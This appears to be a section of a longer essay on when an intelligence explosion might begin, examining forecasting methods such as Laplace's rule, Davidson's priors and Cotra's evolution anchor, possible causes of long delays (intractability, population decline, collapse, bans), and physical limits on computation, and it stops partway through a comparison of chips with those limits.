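The roboticist Moravec made his predictions in *Mind Children*, where he estimated that a brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, eight years before his deadline, and no human-level AI followed. His hardware forecast was good, but anyone who used such forecasts to predict when AI would arrive also had to assume that software would keep up. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 has fared better so far. It once looked eccentric but is now only about three years earlier than the Metaculus date.

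In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so they could not score every forecast for accuracy and instead compared the predictions with one another. Expert predictions looked much like non-expert predictions and like those that had already failed. According to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University has cited a 2012 finding that experts did no better than the public as a reason not to panic over surveys of AI researchers.

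In AI Impacts' surveys, the date experts expected went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. The respondents seem to have been reacting to events, particularly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and the date moved 13 years earlier. If they had only been repeating a convenient interval, the date would have receded by a year each year. An interval of 15 to 25 years is convenient for a forecaster because it is short enough to make the subject urgent and long enough that few people will remember the prediction when it expires.

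Their reaction may still have been wrong. The latest figure, 18 years, is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, and excitement about a new product can shorten forecasts as easily as real progress can. The old failures justify wide error bars on any expert's date. They are weaker evidence that AI is far off, because forecasts made in 2026 could be too late even if those made in 1965 were too early.

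### Hanson's progress poll

From about 2012, Robin Hanson asked around a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He asked this rather than asking for dates because he thought people would judge their own past work better than the future of the whole field. Most answered 5% to 10% and had noticed no acceleration. At those rates, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

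Progress since then is hard to fit to those rates. They imply that between 2012 and 2026 researchers covered only another 3.5% to 7% of the original distance to human ability. In that time, AI systems went from making crude translations to writing most of the code at a leading AI company. A researcher in language or programming who called this a twentieth of that distance would have to think that nearly all the hard problems in the field remained.

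In a later AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues put a similar question to a much larger group, asking what share of the distance to human-level performance their areas had covered since they began working in them. Extending each rate forward, with no acceleration, brought the median area to human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that respondents gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence, and about a tenth of Hanson's shorter estimate. Most respondents now also reported acceleration, with 60% saying that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and 17% saying it had been faster in the first.

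The change from centuries to 19 years suggests that Hanson's method was less stable than it looked. Respondents have to judge how much work remains, and a breakthrough can suddenly change that judgement. Many of Hanson's respondents had also spent their careers on methods that deep learning soon replaced. His poll is still of some use in areas where progress has been slow. A machine that can do everything needs human-level ability in every area, so its arrival depends on the slowest area, not the median one. If robotic dexterity were still advancing 10% of the way to human level every twenty years, full automation could take two centuries even if AI mastered programming tomorrow, though an intelligence explosion driven by software could happen sooner.

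### Laplace's rule and seventy years without success

A forecaster who distrusts both experts and trends can try to rely only on how long people have worked on human-level AI without achieving it. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century. Applied to AI, it counts each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which launched the field, as one failed attempt, for a total of 70 by 2026.

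Let q be the unknown chance of success in any one year. Laplace's rule starts by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened:

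(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If n is 70, this falls to one half when m is 71, so the median date is 71 years away, in 2097. The chance of no success before the year 3000, which is 974 years away, is 71/1,045, or about 7%.

The hazard rate falls as failures accumulate, because each one makes a low value of q more likely. It is 1 in 72 for the next year and would be 1 in 172 after another century of failure. The distribution of waiting times has such a heavy tail that the average wait is infinite, even though the chance of success within ten years is 12%.

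These figures come from counting years and use no information about AI. The same method would give a team that had spent 70 years looking for a perpetual-motion machine a 93% chance of success by the year 3000. The starting assumption also implies, implausibly, that the field had a 50% chance of reaching its goal in its first year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) kept the sequence of trials but replaced the 50% first-trial probability with a more reasonable one. He based it partly on how often researchers achieve other ambitious technical goals or settle famous mathematical conjectures. The prior is "semi-informative" because it uses some general knowledge about research but not how close AI seems to be. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model in diagrams.

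If the first-trial probability is 1/k, the chance of m more failures after n failures becomes (n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. Davidson favoured a first-trial probability of around 1/300 and also considered values from 1/100 to 1/1,000. The table applies these to 70 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the next 10 years | Median wait | Chance of no success before 3000 |
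|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 71 years | 7% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 169 years | 15% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 369 years | 27% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 years | 52% |

Seventy failures are too few to outweigh the starting assumption. Someone who assumed from the beginning that the problem was very hard has learned little from them and should expect a wait of centuries. The argument for a date in the next millennium can therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed difficulty, which nobody can measure.

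Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. His central estimate is higher than the table's figures for his preferred first-trial probability, partly because he counted trials in researcher-years and in the computing power that developers used, as well as in calendar years.

Calendar years are a poor unit for counting trials because a few dozen people worked on AI in 1956 and a large industry does now. Suppose instead that each researcher-year counts as one trial and that the number of researchers doubles every ten years. The next ten years will then contain as many trials as the whole history of the field. Laplace's rule gives even odds of success by the time the number of trials has doubled, so the median wait drops from 71 years to about ten. If the number of researchers stopped growing today, the median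 wait would be about 14 years, and if nine-tenths of them left, it would be about 144.

A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reaches a similar result with a different argument. More people ask when AI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of all the people who ever ask will do so within the last doubling. Someone with no other information should therefore expect to be near AI's arrival. The argument assumes that the growth in interest will end with AI, but interest can also collapse because a field has disappointed its funders, as has happened to AI more than once.

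Counting research effort is an improvement, but that effort does not consist of repeated attempts at the same thing. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* complains that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and calls the model useless. The complaint about meaning is fair, because researchers in 2026 build on earlier findings rather than repeating the attempts of 1956. But a forecaster can still use the model to check whether a confident date depends on good evidence or only on ignoring a long record of failure.

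### How recent progress changes the estimate

The trial model counts 2025 and 2026 as two more failures, which slightly lower the chance of success in the following year. Recording only that AGI has not yet arrived leaves out most of the available evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take seconds. The systems can also sometimes predict better than people which research ideas will work.

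Forecasters can use Bayes's rule to include observed progress. They estimate how much more likely that progress would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it were not, then multiply the prior odds by that ratio. Davidson's prior of 8% is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 11.5.

| How much likelier the progress is if AGI arrives by 2036 | Updated chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 8% |
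| 3 times | 21% |
| 10 times | 47% |
| 30 times | 72% |

The prior matters little when the likelihood ratio is large. Someone who started at 1% instead of 8% would still reach 23% with a ratio of 30.

No one can calculate the ratio precisely. We would expect to see rapid progress on research tasks before AGI, and would probably not see it if AGI were centuries away, which supports a high ratio. A lower ratio is reasonable if the same progress would also have occurred before a slowdown around 2030, when chips or money may run short. The remaining failures also support a lower ratio. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 cannot solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days. Overall, a ratio well above 3 seems justified, which makes AGI within ten years far more likely than the 70 years of failure alone would suggest.

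The same evidence is much less informative about dates centuries away. Suppose a forecaster now gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036. If it has not arrived by then, the trends that justified the 60% will presumably have broken, and the forecaster will need something like the old priors again. After 80 years of failure, Laplace's rule would give an 8% chance of no success before the year 3000, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give 28%. Multiplying these by the 40% chance of no AGI by 2036 gives about 3% and 11%, so a forecaster can expect AGI within a decade and still give a probability of several per cent that it will not arrive before 3000.

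## How the event could be centuries or millennia away

The onset of an intelligence explosion has an even chance of being at least 1,000 years away if the hazard rate, h, satisfies (1 − h)^1000 = ½. That rate is about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,400, which is lower than next year's rate under either Laplace's rule (1 in 72) or Davidson's preferred prior (about 1 in 370).

| Average hazard rate | No onset for 100 years | No onset for 300 years | No onset for 1,000 years |
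|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 81% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The rate can vary from year to year as long as the average stays this low, so a high chance in the near future has to be offset by lower chances later. Someone who gives a 40% chance of onset in the next ten years needs an average annual chance of 1 in 5,400 over the following 990 to reach even odds that onset is more than 1,000 years away. Someone who gives more than 50% for the next ten years can't reach even odds, however low the later rate is.

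A smaller chance of a long delay is much easier to defend. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that something will block progress for a thousand years, making onset impossible during that time, and that otherwise the chance of onset will be 2% a year. The chance of no onset before the year 3000 is then about 10%, almost entirely because of the possible blockage. Possible obstacles include the difficulty of the problem, a shrinking population, the collapse of civilisation and a decision not to build the machines.

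### The computation that evolution performed

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, and it needed an enormous amount of computation. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used an estimate of that amount as one of several biological estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation in full. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying the three figures gives 10^41 operations.

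The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger. The time needed to close this gap depends mostly on how fast training runs grow. The table's last column uses 10^36 operations because Cotra thought better algorithms might reduce the requirement to about that level by 2100.

| Yearly growth in the largest training run | Years to reach 10^41 operations | Years to reach 10^36 operations |
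|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 20 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 36 | 23 |
| 49% | 83 | 54 |
| 10% | 345 | 225 |
| 2% | 1,660 | 1,080 |

The first three growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips provide 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a developer with a fixed budget could sustain 49% growth. The 2% rate would fit a world where chips had stopped improving and spending on them grew no faster than a sluggish economy.

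Training runs could not grow fivefold a year for twenty years, because money or chips would run short well before then. But even growth of 49% a year closes the gap within a century. An error in Cotra's estimate matters much less than the growth rate. If evolution performed ten times as much computation as she estimated, the gap would take 1.4 years longer to close at fivefold growth, six years longer at 49% and 116 years longer at 2%.

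Sempere argues that the estimate is too low because it counts only the neurons. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution would also mean simulating an environment, just as training a program to play Go means keeping track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations a second, a tiny fraction of the 10^25 for the neurons, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere could exceed the capacity of any existing supercomputer. If the environment multiplied the total by ten billion, the delay would grow by 14 years at fivefold annual growth and by more than a thousand years at 2%.

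The estimate could also be too low because evolution on Earth was lucky. In his reply to critics, Chalmers discusses an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligence may evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets with animals. The inhabitants of those planets would still see that it had evolved on their own. If the fraction were one in a trillion, a developer repeating the process would need a trillion attempts on average, or 10^53 operations. Octopuses evolved some intelligence separately, which suggests that intelligence isn't that rare, but they are far from being able to design computers.

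Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report. She reserved another 10% for the possibility that all her biological estimates were too low. Her overall forecast gave transformative AI a 78% chance of arriving before 2100, which leaves 22% for a later date or never. Holden Karnofsky concluded on his blog, Cold Takes, that at the rates of progress she assumed, even the largest amounts of computation she estimated would probably become affordable this century.

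Progress since then has been faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison of forecast and actual rates. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

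The results of 2025 and 2026 also make it less likely that AI needs nearly as much computation as evolution used. Systems that complete research tasks lasting hours needed about a 200-trillionth of that amount. Another of Cotra's estimates, based on the computation in one brain from birth to age 32, was about 10^28 operations. That is 20 times the largest known training run, and computing power growing at 2% a year would reach it in 150 years. Difficulty alone therefore supports a delay of decades, perhaps a century. A delay of a millennium would also require growth in computing power to almost stop.

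### Aaronson's long slog

In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a blog essay, *The Singularity Is Far*, after reading Kurzweil. He accepted that the known laws of physics allow a singularity but doubted that it would come before 2045, "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he wrote, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with obvious potential for surprises along the way.

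His main reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem exactly, know what would count as a solution, and still have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. He thought researchers would have to answer many such questions before reaching human-level AI. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but their greatest predecessors could not have said how far away the proof was. Aaronson had also worked on AI, including a team of football-playing robots at Cornell, and saw a field making exciting progress with a very long way to go. He pointed out that nothing in the history of science suggests a field must be either failing or about to reach its ultimate goal.

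Aaronson gave two further reasons, which concern the future in general. The longer a goal takes to reach, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. The Doomsday Argument also made him somewhat cautious. If civilisations typically grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live near the end, so living at a time of rapid growth does not guarantee a long future. His remaining reason, that other people were already thinking about the singularity, explains his choice of work but is not evidence about the date.

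Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that aircraft and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still did when they were five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady effort, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He also saw a tension in the essay, because if distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong goals, researchers are unlikely to spend millennia approaching the same one.

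Yudkowsky's objection seems right. Not knowing how far away the singularity is calls for wide error bars, which include the next decade as well as the next millennium. Aaronson's main reason also assumes that building AI is like proving a theorem, where preliminary questions have to be answered first. Companies have since trained systems that write programs and prove theorems without first working out what intelligence is, which is the kind of surprise Aaronson allowed for. The remaining work might still be the slog he describes if current methods stall, but his essay has no evidence to distinguish a slog of fifty years from one of five hundred.

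### A proof that AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have a mathematical proof, which would be much stronger evidence than a guess. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. Such a problem may be solvable in principle, but larger versions soon need more time or computing power than anyone could ever have.

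The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any method of machine learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a human being slightly more often than chance:

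Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the human-like ones in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε is a small margin. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

To show that this easy-sounding task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of inputs and outputs and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, the perfect program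 would have to exist. Since no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the argument goes, she can't have an efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. If their proof applied to real AI, the delay could be far longer than a few decades. Suppose the computation required doubled with each extra bit needed to describe a situation. Doubling the world's computing power would then let the engineer handle only one more bit, and centuries of growth might achieve very little.

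In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof requires a learning method that works for every set of examples an efficient program can generate, including sets that resemble nothing people do. Human behaviour is highly structured; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learning method can succeed by exploiting such structure even if it fails on arbitrary data.

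Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also show that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although this is easy. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type can be hard.

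Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. It would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to show that no learning method suits that behaviour as well as convolutional networks suit photographs. Someone could instead look for a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, such as the output of a person encrypting messages with a secret key. But being unable to guess someone's secret key doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is tractable.

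His objection is convincing, so the proof doesn't support a delay of any particular length. The original paper also predicts that AI performance can't scale up, either for the whole mind or for abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving. The eightfold yearly growth in time horizons fits badly with that prediction. METR measures whether systems finish tasks, not whether they work the way people do, but an intelligence explosion requires only that they finish the tasks. Reinforcement learning also relies less on examples of what people did, so even a repaired proof about imitating people might not rule out an onset.

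### A shrinking population

Research could slow drastically because too few people are left to do it. Charles Jones, whose equation for the production of ideas appears in the growth models above, examined this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In most countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady in the long run. If women worldwide permanently averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be about 30% smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, the population would fall by about 1.1% a year.

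In Jones's equation, a shrinking population doesn't merely slow the growth of knowledge. It puts an upper limit on it, because the remaining researchers produce fewer and fewer ideas. If knowledge now grows at a rate g and the number of researchers falls at a rate n, then

final knowledge ÷ present knowledge = (1 + βg/λn)^(1/β)

β is again how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is how much extra researchers help. Suppose that knowledge in the whole economy initially grows by 2% a year, the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. Knowledge would then never double. If AI required it to double, AI would never arrive unless the population recovered.

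The same formula gives a very different result for AI software, because software efficiency is growing much faster at the start. If efficiency is now tripling each year, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, it eventually rises about 6,300-fold, even if the number of AI researchers starts falling by 1% a year today. Population decline can stop AI progress only if the current rapid growth ends first, with much of the progress still to be made.

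A lack of people also wouldn't become the main obstacle unless AI fell short for at least sixty years. The United Nations doesn't expect world population to peak until the mid-2080s, and the number of researchers could keep rising after that if more countries invested in science.

The decline might then last for centuries, but probably not indefinitely. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that keeps growing by 1% a year. Its eight million members would become eight billion in about 700 years, or in about 350 years at 2% a year. This assumes that the community's children keep its habits, which the descendants of large families have often not done.

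In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that even if a period of stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be over a thousand years. That is a good reason to take stagnation seriously, but it is a poor guide to the likely date of a singularity, since the median in his example is still only two centuries.

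AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made this route less plausible. If AI systems take over AI research before the population peaks, the number of births will no longer limit that research.

### Collapse and recovery

A nuclear war, a pandemic or another catastrophe could destroy the industry on which AI depends. Chalmers counted such catastrophes among his defeaters, and Aaronson feared that a planetary collapse might leave no survivors to start again. If people survived, the delay would depend on how quickly they rebuilt.

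If world output fell by 99%, it would have to double between six and seven times to regain its old level. That would take about 126 years at the recent pace of one doubling every 19 years, or about 6,000 years at the pace Hanson estimated for the farming era, one every 909 years. The first figure assumes that survivors keep modern science and institutions, and the second that they lose almost everything except agriculture.

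No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so the evidence on recovery is indirect. The city of Rome didn't regain its ancient population until the twentieth century, but in the meantime scholars in Constantinople, Baghdad and China preserved and added to human knowledge. A worldwide collapse might leave no such places. But survivors would inherit books, domesticated crops and huge quantities of refined metal, and would know that electricity and computers were possible. MacAskill thinks they would probably rebuild, but worries that we have already burned much of the most accessible coal, which would make a second industrial revolution harder.

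Recovery in a century or two seems plausible after a disaster that left some industrial countries working. A delay of several thousand years would require a much deeper collapse, or several in a row. If each civilisation takes 1,000 years to rise and fall and has a 20% chance of starting an intelligence explosion before it falls, the chance that three in a row fail to start one is 51%, which gives a median delay of about 3,000 years.

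Rapid progress in AI leaves less time for a collapse to come first. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe severe enough to cause a collapse were 0.5%, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of one would be 39% over a century but 5% over ten years. But progress could also increase the yearly chance, for example by making it easier to design a dangerous virus.

A smaller disaster, such as a war that destroyed the factories of TSMC and ASML, would set AI back by years, perhaps a decade or more. But the knowledge would survive, and governments would have strong reasons to rebuild.

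### Refusing to build it

People could also decide not to build AI that improves itself. The main calls for restraint in 2026 were for slower progress. In September, Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host outside evaluators and coordinate their pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. If these measures worked, they might delay the onset of a singularity by several years. A complete five-year halt would lower the average hazard rate over a thousand years by only 0.5% of its value.

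Other proposals have no end date. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support for it. Meeting these conditions might take a decade, or it might never happen, so such a ban could cause a delay of any length if it stayed in force.

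Keeping a ban in force for centuries would be very difficult. For even odds of lasting 1,000 years, its chance of failing must average no more than 0.07% a year. If any of twenty governments could break it independently, each would have to do so no more than once in 29,000 years on average.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is one of the most successful agreements of its kind. India, Pakistan and North Korea have still tested nuclear weapons since then, although India and Pakistan never joined. That is an average of one new nuclear power every 19 years. At that rate, an AI ban that a single breach could end would have a 50% chance of lasting about 13 years. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a country that secretly built a few bombs gained protection from its rivals, whereas one that built an uncontrollable AI might endanger itself. But a government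 that expected to control the AI would have a stronger motive to cheat than any country has had to build a bomb.

Inspectors enforcing a ban would have some advantages at present, because the most advanced systems need data centres that consume as much power as a city. Epoch AI already tracks these data centres with satellite images and building permits. But the advantages would shrink as training became cheaper. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train now. If a ban stopped research on algorithms but chips kept improving at their present rate, the cost would fall to about $340,000 in 20 years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, it would fall to about $300 in ten years. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover much of chip design and computer science as well as the largest training runs.

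Past refusals of technology that lasted for centuries depended on isolation. Japan's rulers restricted contact with the outside world from the 1630s until the 1850s and let firearms stagnate for most of that time. The policy lasted partly because Japan faced no serious foreign threat, and it ended soon after American warships arrived. A worldwide ban would have no outsiders to end it, but every power would have to hold back at the same time, and future governments would have to continue doing so.

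A single world government could solve the problem of rivals, and AI could help it to last. Automated inspection would avoid the problems of human inspectors, who retire, take bribes and gradually forget why the rules were made. But a system reliable enough to enforce a ban for a thousand years might have to be nearly as advanced as the systems the ban was meant to prevent. A ban could also last without much enforcement if people lost interest in building such machines, but there was little sign of that in 2026, when income from advanced AI was still rising quickly.

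Recent progress in AI has made a ban more likely, because it has given governments a reason to act that they lacked when capable AI looked distant. It has also made a ban harder to maintain, because a country or company could now gain more by breaking it. History suggests that a ban could plausibly last a few decades, but there is no precedent for one lasting a thousand years.

A ban that lasted only decades might still delay a singularity by centuries. If it held until the end of this century, the world's population would be past its expected peak, and the number of researchers might have begun to fall. If chip factories had closed and few people still knew how to train large systems, restarting the work could be slow even after the ban ended.

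## Physical limits on a single computer

Wars, bans and shortages could delay an intelligence explosion, but the laws of physics limit how far it could go. Physicists have calculated how much a computer of a given mass, size or power supply could do, whatever its design. Most of these limits are tens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above present technology. The limit on energy efficiency is much closer, and chips could approach it within several decades through ordinary progress.

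### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer can't erase a bit, a single 0 or 1, without releasing some heat. The least possible amount is

heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could pay for some 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

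Erasing a bit produces heat because the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Erasure sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so the information about its old value has to go somewhere else. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, their entropy (a measure of disorder) rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

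Cooling a computer on Earth to a very low temperature would not save energy overall, although the formula seems to favour it. The computer must eventually pass its heat to surroundings at about 300 kelvins, and even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly as much energy as the cooling saved.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer found that only logical operations that lose information must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. John von Neumann had supposed that every logical operation must. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. AND outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses information.

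Reversible computing avoids the loss by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The leftover bits would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy out its answer and then run backwards, returning all the other bits to their starting values. In principle, it can also return the energy used in each step to a battery.

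Reversible computers are still laboratory experiments. Markov describes superconducting circuits, running at 4 kelvins, that release less heat than the Landauer limit but apparently can't be scaled up to a useful size. In ordinary chips, 30% to 60% of the energy goes into wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them, and reversible logic would not reduce that. A reversible computer would also have to erase its errors, which releases heat. Reversible computing could greatly raise the limit on efficiency, but nobody has shown that a large machine could work this way.

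### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another. In the 1990s, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is its average energy above the lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. If each logical operation requires such a change, then

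operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

The Margolus–Levitin limit allows 6 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule of energy the computer contains. Because the limit depends on the energy contained, not the energy used up, it applies to reversible computers too. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because ten processors with a tenth of the energy each would each run at a tenth of the speed.

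Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. It is usually given as mc²/h (where h is 2πħ), which is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for one kilogram. The newer limit is exactly four times higher for the same mass. Bremermann's number has held up better than his derivation. Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

The newer limit also depends on an assumption. Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that some quantum systems could compute arbitrarily fast with a given amount of energy, and that a firm speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals can travel.

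Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches its own bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton, and because R is so small, it would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. Lloyd calculated that it would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Whether anyone could program it or read the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't have.

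### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the ultimate laptop. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules of energy (E = mc²). If the laptop used all of this energy for logical operations, it would perform 5.4 × 10^50 per second.

The laptop would no longer be solid, because it would have to turn its entire mass into usable energy. Lloyd modelled it as a litre of radiation at about 590 million kelvins, nearly forty times the temperature of the Sun's centre, and compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. Its entropy determines how many states it could be in, and therefore its memory of 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could change about 10^19 times a second, or some ten billion times while a light signal crossed the machine. Separate parts would therefore have to do most of the calculation in parallel.

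Correcting errors would be the worst problem. The laptop would have to erase its mistakes and radiate the information away as heat. At its working temperature, a one-litre cube radiates 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. That would let it correct only about one error in every ten billion operations. It would also need to draw that much power, equivalent to replacing its whole mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a computer would have to run below the maximum speed.

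Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, giving a total of 10^40 operations a second. This seems less fanciful, since small quantum computers were already storing bits on single nuclei when he wrote. But they had fewer than ten bits, and reading the memory of a much larger machine would be difficult. Reading 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would take thousands of years.

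If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, this computer's 10^40 operations a second would release 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. With a kilowatt of cooling, it could erase a bit in only one of every 30 million billion operations. Reaching Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter would therefore require almost perfect reversible computing.

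Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take about 250 years to close the gap of forty orders of magnitude between the computers of his day, which performed about 10^10 operations a second, and the ultimate laptop. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend could continue that long. Markov gives Lloyd's estimate as 150 years. Forty orders of magnitude is 133 doublings, which would take 266 years at exactly two years each.

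### How close chips and brains are

Today's chips perform about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note. To compare this with the Landauer limit, Forethought assumes that an operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are lost because two numbers go in and only one comes out, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At room temperature, a perfect irreversible chip could then perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips.

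The table compares a chip that draws one kilowatt with the possible ceilings.

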